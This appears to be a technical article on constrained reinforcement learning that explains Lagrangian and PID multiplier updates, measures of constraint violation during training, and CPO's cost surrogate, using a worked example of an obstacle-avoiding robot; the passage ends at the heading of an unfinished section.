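# Keeping safety constraints satisfied while a reinforcement learning agent is still learning: on-policy and off-policy methods

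## Constrained reinforcement learning and the two ways of using data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. When the agent controls a physical machine, some of its errors break things or hurt people. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of methods for limiting such harm. In its most common form, constrained reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a second number, the cost, whenever it does something unsafe, and a designer sets a limit on the total cost. With many methods, the agent is within the limit, or close to it, by the end of training. It is harder to keep the agent within the limit during training, which is when the damage happens if a robot learns on a factory floor.

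The example used throughout is a robot that drives across a cluttered room to a goal. It earns reward for reaching the goal and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it touches an obstacle. An attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps, and the designer tolerates an average of up to 25 steps of contact per episode. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a widely used set of simulated test tasks, consists of problems of this kind.

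### States, actions and values

The state *s* is what the robot senses at a given moment: its speed, the direction of the goal, the distances to nearby obstacles. The action *a* is a motor command. A policy π is a rule that gives each action a probability π(a|s) in each state, and learning means changing this rule. The performance of a policy is its expected total reward, the return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

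The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Three further quantities describe a policy state by state, in the notation of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). The value function V(s) is the expected return from state *s* onwards if the robot follows its policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Suppose the robot is beside a crate, where V(s) is 20. If Q(s,a) for squeezing past the crate is 23, that action has an advantage of 3.

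The advantage is defined the same way for costs. If the expected number of further contacts is 15 from the robot's current position, and 21 if it squeezes past, the cost advantage A_C of squeezing past is 6.

### A limit in place of a fine

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the formal version of this problem: states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, plus a cost function and a cost limit *d*. The expected total cost of a policy is

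J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

and the feasible set contains every policy that respects the limit, Π_C = {π : J_C(π) ≤ d}. The task is to find the policy with the highest J(π) inside Π_C. With several kinds of cost, each has its own limit. Experimenters often drop the discount and count the cost per episode, and the examples below do the same.

The obvious alternative, subtracting a fixed penalty for each contact from the reward and running ordinary reinforcement learning, can make unsafe behavior worthwhile. In OpenAI's example, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, so reckless driving is profitable if trips pay well enough.

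Tuning a fixed penalty may not produce the best policy that meets the safety limit. Suppose the robot is limited to an average of 25 contacts per episode and knows two routes. A detour has a return of 20 per episode and causes 15 contacts, while a shortcut through the clutter has a return of 38 and causes 55. With a penalty of λ per contact, the penalized returns are 20 − 15λ for the detour and 38 − 55λ for the shortcut, which are equal at λ = 0.45. The robot always takes the shortcut if the penalty is smaller, making more than twice the permitted contacts, and always takes the detour if it is larger, leaving ten permitted contacts unused. The best feasible policy takes the shortcut in a quarter of episodes, which averages 25 contacts and a return of 24.5. No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimum, because at λ = 0.45 every mixture of the two routes has the same penalized return.

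Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for a textbook problem: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. Every penalty weight below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives one that stays further below it than necessary. They also point out that finding a workable weight can take repeated training, with seven complete runs needed in an example about shrinking a neural network to half its size. On a physical robot, each failed run would cause more collisions.

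Even at the right fine, an optimiser can return the shortcut policy. This is compatible with the theorem, recalled by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that constrained reinforcement learning has "zero duality gap". The theorem says that at the right fine, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, but it does not guarantee that an optimiser will return the policy we want. The robot example fits the theorem, since at λ = 0.45 either route is worth 13.25, and adding back 0.45 for each of the 25 permitted contacts gives 24.5.

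Ray, Achiam and Amodei also argue, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not ensure safety during training. A limit at least expresses the requirement in units a designer can check, but, as they acknowledge, it does not provide a method for meeting it. Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

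### One on-policy update and one off-policy update

Methods for this problem can be grouped by the data they learn from. An on-policy method learns only from data the current policy has just generated. The standard examples are trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

In one TRPO update the robot runs its current policy πₖ for a batch of, say, 20 episodes. The algorithm estimates the advantage of each action in the batch and looks for a new policy π that makes the advantageous actions more likely:

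maximise E[ π(a|s)/πₖ(a|s) · A(s,a) ], subject to average KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The ratio corrects for π choosing the recorded actions more or less often than πₖ did. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and δ sets the size of the trust region, the range of policies around πₖ for which the batch is still useful. The limit is needed because the batch contains only states that πₖ visits, which become irrelevant if the new policy drives into a different part of the room. For the same reason, the algorithm discards the whole batch after the update and gathers a new one. PPO uses the same kind of batch but replaces the hard limit with something that takes less computation, usually clipping the ratio so that pushing it far from 1 brings no gain.

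On-policy methods need a lot of experience because they discard each batch after using it. Spoor and colleagues trained PPO for 35 million steps per run in batches of 20,000, so each run used and discarded 1,750 batches. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software toolkit for safe driving research, also reports that on-policy constrained methods need tens of millions of interactions.

An off-policy method keeps its data. After every step the robot writes a record (s, a, r, c, s′) into a replay buffer, where s′ is the state that followed. For an update the algorithm draws records at random, some of them minutes old and some from a policy it abandoned long ago. The policy that produced a record is the behaviour policy, and the policy under training is the target policy. For each record the algorithm computes

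y = r + γ·Q(s′, a′), with a′ chosen by the target policy

and moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards y. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher Q. An old record remains valid because the room's response to action *a* in state *s* is the same whichever policy chose *a*. Only a′ depends on the policy, and the algorithm chooses that afresh. Records leave the buffer only when it is full, oldest first.

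The deep Q-network (DQN) does this for a finite list of actions and picks the one with the highest Q. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous commands such as motor torques. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) describes it as jointly training a Q estimate and a policy that outputs a single action per state. Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps the policy random by adding a reward bonus for randomness, which sustains exploration.

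The two approaches estimate a policy's safety cost differently. An on-policy method can average the contacts in its latest batch. A replay buffer mixes costs from many policies, so an off-policy method trains a cost critic, a second Q estimate Q_C with *c* in place of *r*. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a typical layout: a SAC policy, two reward critics, one cost critic, and slowly updated copies of the critics for computing y.

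### The Lagrangian method

The most widely used way to impose the limit works with either kind of data. It keeps the fine but adjusts it during training. The Lagrangian combines return and cost,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

and the algorithm raises L by changing the policy while it lowers L by changing λ, the multiplier. In practice it alternates an ordinary policy update with

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(πₖ) − d))

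where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while there is room to spare. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violation. Turning PPO or SAC into a constrained algorithm takes little code, since the policy update only needs A − λA_C in place of A. Beside the crate, squeezing past scores 3 − 0.45 × 6 = 0.3 at a multiplier of 0.45, so the robot still does it. At 0.6 the score is −0.6 and the robot learns to stop.

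The weakness appears when the robot discovers something new. Suppose it has known only the detour, at 15 contacts per episode, its multiplier is zero, and it now finds the shortcut. Let each policy update move its average number of contacts per episode by 10 towards whichever route is better at the current multiplier, and let η = 0.01.

| Batch | Contacts per episode | Multiplier after the batch |
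| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 35 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 55 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.80 |

The shortcut remains worthwhile until the multiplier passes 0.45, and the multiplier rises only as violations accumulate. Five batches in a row exceed the limit. At 20 episodes per batch, the robot makes 4,300 contacts over those five batches, while the limit allows 2,500. The multiplier then stays too high, and the robot makes 15 contacts per episode until batch 13. After that, it cycles through 15, 25, 35 and 25 contacts per episode, so the average is exactly at the limit but one policy in four exceeds it.

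Jumping straight to the best multiplier does not solve the problem. With the policy held fixed, L is linear in λ, so the best multiplier is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value whenever it is above. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and propose a modified objective to soften it. Updating λ in small steps avoids the jump but causes the lag.

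The convergence theory also assumes this lag. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual conditions. All step sizes must shrink at suitable rates, and the critics must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all, so that each part can be updated as if the faster ones had already settled. Under these conditions the process converges to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem, but this guarantee covers only the end point. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that with a slow multiplier, the agent may pass through many policies that violate the constraints before the penalty takes full effect. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of safety as only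 asymptotic. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the controller followed electricity demand closely early in training but broke its temperature limits, and it came within them only as the multipliers grew.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues recognised the multiplier update as a familiar device from control engineering. A controller that reacts to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and integral controllers tend to overshoot and oscillate. Their analysis makes this precise. Write x for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the loss to minimise and g(x) for the amount by which the cost misses the limit. In continuous time the method follows ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g and λ̇ = αg. Differentiating the equation for x and substituting the one for λ gives

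ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

which describes a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the system back towards the limit and A acts as friction. With too little friction the cost swings back and forth across the limit.

Their remedy is the full PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain method. The proportional term responds to a violation at once. In the equation above, it adds β∇g∇gᵀ to A, where β is the term's strength, and this addition can only increase the friction. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before the cost reaches the limit.

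If the robot's controller keeps K_I = 0.01 and adds K_P = 0.02, the cost now peaks at 45, and the excess summed over the first nine batches drops from 90 to 50. With K_D = 0.03 as well, the multiplier reaches 0.60 in batch 3, the cost peaks at 35, and the excess falls to 40. The violations are smaller but still occur.

Using PPO in Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues saw the plain method oscillate or overshoot in most tasks. Proportional control damped most of it, and derivative control removed the overshoot in the task they show. A larger K_I alone also suppressed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. Ramirez and colleagues found that the Lagrangian method reaches the constrained solution on their cosine problem if its multiplier has a proportional term with enough damping.

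Later comparisons are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain Lagrangian versions of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update, a PID update and the best fixed multiplier from a sweep of 25 values, on eight tasks with two cost limits each. Over the last 5% of training, the average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings for the plain update and in 7 each for PID and the fixed multiplier. This is weak evidence against PID as a damper, because they tried only one PID setting, with no derivative term, and measured costs at the end of training, whereas Stooke and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce violations during training. The results do count against the expectation that the plain update eventually satisfies the constraint, since its average cost was still over the limit in a quarter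 of the settings after 35 million steps.

PID control can also fail when the limit is tight and the first policy is very unsafe, because the running sum grows quickly. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes this problem and replaces the sum with a weighted average. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and cancels them. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

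All of these rules set the fine from costs that the robot has already incurred. Even the derivative term only extrapolates from the last two batches, so the fine responds to a sudden change in behaviour only after it has happened. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an on-policy method, instead restricts the policy update itself, before the robot acts on the new policy. So do methods built on Lyapunov functions, which bound the future cost from each state.

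## What it means to satisfy a constraint during training

A robot can keep to its limit "during training" by one measure and break it by another, because the phrase can refer to the policies the robot uses, the episodes it runs or the single steps it takes. Papers in this field make at least five different claims, which the table states for a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, where Cₖ is the actual number of contacts in episode k.

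| Claim | Condition | For the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible at convergence | J_C(πₖ) settles at or below d | The finished policy averages at most 25 contacts |
| Every policy feasible | J_C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k | Every policy it ever uses averages at most 25 |
| Bounded total violation | Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d) ≤ B | The excesses over 25, added up over all of training, stay below a fixed number |
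| Safe episodes | P(Cₖ ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ for every k | Each episode has, say, a 95% chance of at most 25 contacts |
| No unsafe state | P(Cₖ = 0) = 1 for every k | It never touches an obstacle |

An agent that never enters an unsafe state satisfies all the other claims too. If every policy is feasible, the total violation is zero and the policy at convergence is feasible. A fixed bound B on the total violation also gives feasibility at convergence, because a total that never passes B cannot include infinitely many episodes that exceed the limit by, say, one contact. Many theorems prove only that the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so unsafe episodes can recur forever at longer and longer intervals.

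None of the three claims about average cost implies that individual episodes are safe, and a policy can be infeasible even if most of its episodes are safe. For example, a policy with no contacts in 97% of episodes and 1,000 in each of the other 3% passes a test that requires 95% of episodes to be safe. But it averages 30 contacts per episode, so it is infeasible if the limit on the average is lower than that.

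### Feasible policies with terrible episodes

Suppose a policy drives without touching anything in 98% of episodes, but in the other 2% the robot is wedged against a crate for all 1,000 steps. The average is 20 contacts per episode, so the policy is feasible. The training runs of Spoor and colleagues lasted 35 million steps, or 35,000 episodes of this length. A robot that used only policies like this one for that long would spend about 700 episodes wedged against a crate without ever using an infeasible policy. The problem is also hard to detect, because a batch of 20 episodes has a 67% chance of containing no wedged episode and so showing a cost of zero. Otherwise the batch averages 50 or more.

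A less extreme policy can also be feasible on average while exceeding the limit of 25 contacts in most episodes. For example, a policy that makes 30 contacts in 80% of episodes and none in the rest averages 24.

A designer can make most episodes safe by tightening the limit on the average cost. Since costs are never negative, the chance of 26 or more contacts is at most J_C/26, so an average of 1.3 guarantees at most 25 contacts in at least 95% of episodes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the corresponding inequality for avoiding contact altogether, which is that the probability of entering any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. With this bound, the designer would have to lower the limit from 25 to 0.05 to keep the chance of any contact to at most 5%.

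Tightening the limit in this way is crude because it can reject policies that rarely cause any contact. A policy that wedges the robot in one episode in 1,000 and makes no contact in the rest averages one contact per episode, so the tightened limit rejects it, although its chance of any contact is only 0.1%. More generally, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of harm without being equivalent to it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts from the probability of staying safe and replaces it with an average over time, which is easier to optimise. The averaged condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient, so the paper also tightens the limit, by an amount chosen to preserve safety up to a given time horizon.

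Requiring a constraint to hold only on average does not always allow more reward. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If total damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If total damage only has to average 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but the randomised one does more than 5 damage in about a third of its episodes, and 20 or more in about one in 38.

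In the theorems below that promise zero violation during training, "with high probability" means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner uses is feasible in expectation. The δ covers the risk that unlucky data mislead the algorithm, not the chance of a bad episode. A learner that used the wedging policy throughout would therefore satisfy such a theorem. Work aimed at planetary exploration and healthcare uses stricter conditions. For example, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies constraints that must hold with probability one, even during training.

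### Why safe episodes must not cancel unsafe ones

Averaging can also hide violations across policies. Suppose training alternates between a policy that averages 5 contacts and one that averages 45. The mean is exactly 25, yet every second policy breaks the limit by 20. Whether a theorem detects this depends on how it adds up the violations:

signed violation = Σₖ (J_C(πₖ) − d)

positive violation = Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)

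After 1,000 of these policies, the signed violation is zero and the positive violation is 10,000. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this effect "error cancellations". A bound on the positive sum implies the same bound on the signed sum, but not the other way round. Later papers call the positive measure strong and the signed measure weak.

The positive sum is the right measure for training because harm does not reverse. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that driving too carefully in the next episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall. They also show that cancellation occurs in practice and is not just a weakness of the proofs, since the plain Lagrangian method oscillates around the solution. Its theorems cover the average of its policies, not the latest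 one. In the earlier example, the robot's multiplier ended in a cycle of 15, 25, 35 and 25 contacts. The signed violation over that cycle is zero, but the positive violation grows by 10 every four batches for as long as training lasts. If the robot drew one of the four policies at random for each episode, it would meet the limit on average, as the theory guarantees, but that guarantee does not cover the episodes in which the robot learned those policies.

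Rewards can cancel in the same way. The usual measure of learning speed is regret, the return of the best feasible policy minus the return of the policy in use, summed over episodes. An infeasible policy can have negative regret because its return can be higher, as with the shortcut, which returns 38 while the best feasible policy returns 24.5. A learner that breaks the limit often enough can therefore appear to learn faster than is possible while staying within the limit.

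The positive sum still consists of expected costs, so the wedging policy adds nothing to it. It also counts one excess of 975 the same as 975 excesses of one. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, motivate the sum with power grids, where repeated overloads build up mechanical and thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches can do irreversible harm. The sum suits power grids well, but anaesthesia seems to need a condition on single episodes or steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) comes closer to this by setting a limit at each step, so that low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. However, it allows violations during exploration and bounds only their sum.

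### Before the first update

What an agent must know in advance to satisfy a constraint depends on the stage of training. The first stage, before any update, is the hardest because the agent has no data it could use to make its initial policy safe. Early in training, it has tried most actions rarely or never. Later, its estimates are good, but its policy is still changing. At convergence, only the final policy matters.

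Suppose the robot starts in front of two doors. One leads to a clear room and the other to a corridor so narrow that the robot scrapes the wall for the whole episode, making 1,000 contacts. The robot may know where each door leads, but not which place causes the contacts. To average at most 25 contacts, it must choose the bad door with a probability of at most 2.5%. A feasible policy therefore goes left at most 2.5% of the time if the left door is bad and at least 97.5% of the time if the right door is bad, and no policy can do both. So however the robot picks its first policy, even at random, that policy is infeasible with probability at least one half for at least one of the two door arrangements.

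The robot needs to know *which* policy is safe. Knowing that a feasible policy exists doesn't help, since one exists in both arrangements, and neither does knowing its cost, which is zero in both. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) also concludes that an agent with no information about the system cannot achieve zero violation with high probability, and therefore assumes a safe baseline policy. Müller and colleagues attribute the limitation to exploring an unknown CMDP, regardless of the algorithm.

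The total violation can still be bounded. If the robot picks a door at random, its first policy has an expected cost of 500, which is 475 above the limit. After one episode it has learned which door is bad, so the total violation stays at 475.

Knowing the transition probabilities does not remove the need for a safe initial policy. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers the case of known transitions and unknown costs. According to Efroni and colleagues, its guarantee still requires a safe initial policy and assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

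A robot with a safe policy can explore a little even in its first episode. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a separate argument for that episode, in which the algorithm mixes the safe policy with an untested one and assumes the worst about the untested one. If the robot's safe policy averages 15 contacts and an untested policy could make 1,000, the mixture meets the limit of 25 if it runs the untested policy with probability at most (25 − 15)/(1,000 − 15), or about 1%. If the safe policy averages 24, that maximum drops to about 0.1%. The mixture meets the limit only in expectation, and an episode that runs the untested policy may well have 1,000 contacts.

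### Early training with a safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that every policy the learner uses during training can satisfy the constraint if the learner starts with a strictly safe policy, one whose cost is below the limit. The proof assumes finite numbers of states S and actions A, episodes of H steps, and costs between 0 and 1 per step.

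Their algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses these counts to estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward and a penalty to the estimated cost. Both shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the count, so halving the penalty on an action takes four times as many tries. With probability at least 1 − δ, the penalty is large enough that no policy's true cost exceeds its penalised cost, so any policy whose penalised cost is within the limit is feasible. Among these policies, the algorithm chooses the one with the highest reward, including bonuses, which encourages it to try actions it has rarely tried.

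At first the penalties are so large that even the safe policy does not qualify. The algorithm uses it anyway, relying on the outside assurance that it is safe, until the policy's penalised cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. For a safe policy that averages 15 contacts against a limit of 25, the midpoint is 20. After that, policies close to the safe one also qualify, and the permitted set grows as the counts rise.

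This caution can delay improvement for a long time. The bound on the number of opening episodes is of order H⁴S³A, divided by the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit (or by the square of the gap if it is below 1). For a toy problem with five states, five actions, five steps and a gap of 1, this is about 390,000 episodes before constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound and may be far too pessimistic, but Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented the algorithm in *DOPE* and found that it fell back on the safe policy for long stretches and kept losing reward at a steady rate over many episodes.

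DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration) keeps the cost penalty and adds a second source of optimism. Besides the reward bonus, it considers every transition model that is consistent with the data and plans with the most favourable one. Optimism alone would be unsafe, since a policy can meet the limit in a favourable model and break it in the real environment. The penalty guards against this, while the extra optimism keeps the algorithm exploring. The guarantee is again zero violation with high probability. The regret bound is of order

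H³ · S · √(AK) / (d − c₀)

over K episodes, where c₀ is the safe policy's cost. This is smaller than the bound of Liu and colleagues by a factor of √S, and DOPE also lost less reward in simulations. The denominator shows why the quality of the starting policy matters: the bound is ten times larger for a safe policy that averages 24 contacts than for one that averages 15.

Later work reduces the reliance on the safe policy. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves zero violation for linear CMDPs, in which a fixed set of features describes the states and actions. Its algorithm runs the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent can switch to a given safe policy in the middle of an episode, as long as it does so before the last moment when switching is still safe.

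All of this assumes that someone can supply a safe policy. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, argue that in many complex real tasks nobody knows one, which also limits Lyapunov methods, since these start from a feasible baseline policy. They instead use an ensemble of neural networks to estimate the probability of a violation, and choose the least risky action. That may well reduce early violations, but it cannot guarantee that there will be none, because before the first episode the networks have no more information about the two doors than the robot does. CPO has a recovery step for an infeasible policy, but it applies only after the policy has broken the limit.

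### Later updates without a safe policy

If nobody can supply a safe policy, the best available guarantee is that violations stay small in total. Efroni and colleagues proved such guarantees for unknown finite CMDPs. One of their algorithms solves a linear program before each episode to find the best policy in the most favourable model consistent with the data. Its positive violation grows no faster than √K, up to logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. They could prove the √K rate only for the signed violation of their two Lagrangian algorithms, which need less computation. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better, which matters because many practical algorithms are Lagrangian.

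The second algorithm of Liu and colleagues assumes that the learner knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. Its total violation stays below a constant, however long training lasts, but the total is a signed sum, so episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. A learner that alternated between 5 and 45 contacts would satisfy the same bound. The proof relies on this offsetting. The algorithm aims for a cost slightly below the limit, with a margin that shrinks over time, and the margin accumulated over the whole run offsets the accumulated errors. The constant is also large. Its leading term is the violation the agent would incur by exceeding the limit as much as possible in each of the first C″ episodes, and for the toy problem C″ is again about 390,000 before constants and logarithms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint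 in its initial episodes.

Müller and colleagues answered the open question in 2024. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that makes the multiplier decay slightly at each update. These terms damp the oscillation, much as proportional control does in the spring equation, so the policies converge instead of circling. The positive violation then grows no faster than K^0.93. This rules out violating the limit by a fixed amount in a constant share of episodes, since at most about K^0.93/ε episodes can exceed it by ε or more. But the bound on the average excess per episode shrinks very slowly. Halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at a √K rate.

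In simulations by Müller and colleagues, the damping worked better than their theorem suggests. They used random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflict. The plain Lagrangian method kept violating the limit throughout, and changing its learning rate altered the speed of the oscillation but not its size. With damping, the oscillation settled down. By the signed measure, however, the plain method looked better. These results support the damping more than the theorem, because they tuned the parameters by experiment instead of using the theoretical settings, which would have needed many episodes to show any benefit.

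Later papers improved the rate. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) reaches √K for both regret and positive violation. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) does the same for linear CMDPs. It also changes the multiplier update to accumulate only positive estimated violations, so a safe episode cannot offset a later unsafe one.

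Zuo and colleagues have the strongest violation bound of this group. Like Liu and colleagues, they use a shrinking safety margin, but theirs must cover the estimation and optimisation errors in every episode, not just in total. The positive violation then stays constant up to logarithmic factors. The tradeoff is a regret of K^(5/6), so halving the bound on the average loss of reward takes 64 times as many episodes. The learner does not need a safe policy, but it must be given the gap between the limit and the cost of some strictly safe policy. Müller and colleagues also use that gap to set the parameters in their theorem.

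| Algorithm | Known at the start | Violation over K episodes | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, linear programming | A strictly safe policy | Zero | √K |
| Bura and colleagues, DOPE | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Zero | √K |
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | That a feasible policy exists | √K, positive | √K |
| Efroni and colleagues, Lagrangian | That a strictly safe policy exists | √K, signed | √K |
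| Liu and colleagues, Lagrangian | The cost of a strictly safe policy | Constant, signed | √K |
| Müller and colleagues, damped Lagrangian | The gap below the limit | K^0.93, positive | K^0.93 |
| Zuo and colleagues, damped, with margin | The gap below the limit | Near constant, positive | K^(5/6) |

The near-constant result requires the gap, which means that some policy meets the limit with enough room to spare for a margin. Limits on single steps can be harder to meet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) proves that, in its setting with a hard limit at every step, violation must grow at least as fast as √(HK) in the worst case.

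### Convergence

The last stage concerns only whether the finished policy is feasible, and theorems about it can be misread as covering the learning period too. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) guarantees "zero violation" for the policy that the algorithm returns, but during learning the algorithm only keeps violations bounded. To return a policy within ε of the best reward, it needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes if the policy may exceed the limit by ε. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, it needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ measures how far below the limit the safest policies stay. In the toy problem with ζ = 1, strict feasibility takes 25 times as many episodes.

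Convergence of the average policy is also a different result from convergence of the latest policy. Someone who stops training and deploys the latest policy needs the second result, which both Müller and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues prove for their algorithms. With the plain Lagrangian method, training could stop when the robot has the policy with 35 contacts.

The finite-state algorithms in the table all learn from every earlier episode, whichever policy produced it, so they are off-policy in their use of data. They are safe, or nearly safe, because they count visits to measure how uncertain each estimate is. The robot's sensors give continuous readings, so it almost never sees the same state twice, and its counts would stay at one. Algorithms for linear CMDPs avoid this problem by measuring uncertainty in terms of features, but a neural network offers no comparable guarantee. CPO instead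 limits the size of each policy change. Efroni and colleagues describe it as a practical version of conservative exploration that updates its baseline at each iteration.

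## The trust-region guarantee of Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO must estimate a new policy's constraint cost before adopting it, using only data from the old policy. Running the new policy would measure that cost directly, but only after the robot had made the contacts the constraint is meant to limit. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the estimate can be from the true cost.

### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

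Suppose the robot's route passes a side passage that ends in a gap too narrow for it. The robot enters the passage with probability p and, once inside, tries to push through the gap, also with probability p. If it tries, it gets stuck and makes 1,000 contacts. Otherwise it makes none. The average is therefore 1,000p² contacts per episode, which is 10 for the current policy, with p = 0.1. A candidate with p = 0.175 would average 30.6, which is over the limit of 25.

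An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 gives the exact difference between two policies:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ], with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′

Here ρ_π′ is the new policy's state distribution, the share of discounted time it spends in each state, and A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy. The identity holds because an advantage is how much one action changes the expected total cost. Adding these changes along an episode of the new policy gives the difference between the cost it incurs and the cost expected under the old policy.

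The example has no discounting, so visits per episode replace ρ/(1−γ). At the entrance, the expected number of contacts under the current policy is 10. Entering raises this to 100, an advantage of 90, and driving past lowers it to zero, an advantage of −10. The candidate's average advantage there is 0.175 × 90 − 0.825 × 10 = 7.5. Inside the passage, forcing the gap has an advantage of 900 and turning back has one of −100, so the candidate's average is 75. The candidate enters the passage in 17.5% of episodes, so the total difference is 7.5 + 0.175 × 75 = 20.6. Adding this to the current policy's 10 contacts gives the correct value for the candidate, 30.6.

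The difficulty is the figure of 17.5%. In a real room, how often a new policy reaches each state depends on physics that the robot has not modelled. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, use the old policy's state distribution instead, which the batch does sample. For costs, this gives the surrogate

L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C(s,a) ], with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π′

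The current policy reaches the second decision in 10% of episodes, so the surrogate estimate of the candidate's cost is 10 + 7.5 + 0.1 × 75 = 25. The candidate appears to meet the limit exactly, but its true cost is 5.6 contacts higher.

Schulman and colleagues explain that the surrogate misses some of the cost because it accounts for the first time the new policy acts differently from the old one in an episode, but not for later differences. The error therefore shrinks with the square of the change in the policy, which makes small updates safer. In the example, the error is exactly 1,000 × 0.075², or about 5.6. A candidate that moved only half as far, to p = 0.1375, would have an error of about 1.4.

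### Bounding the error

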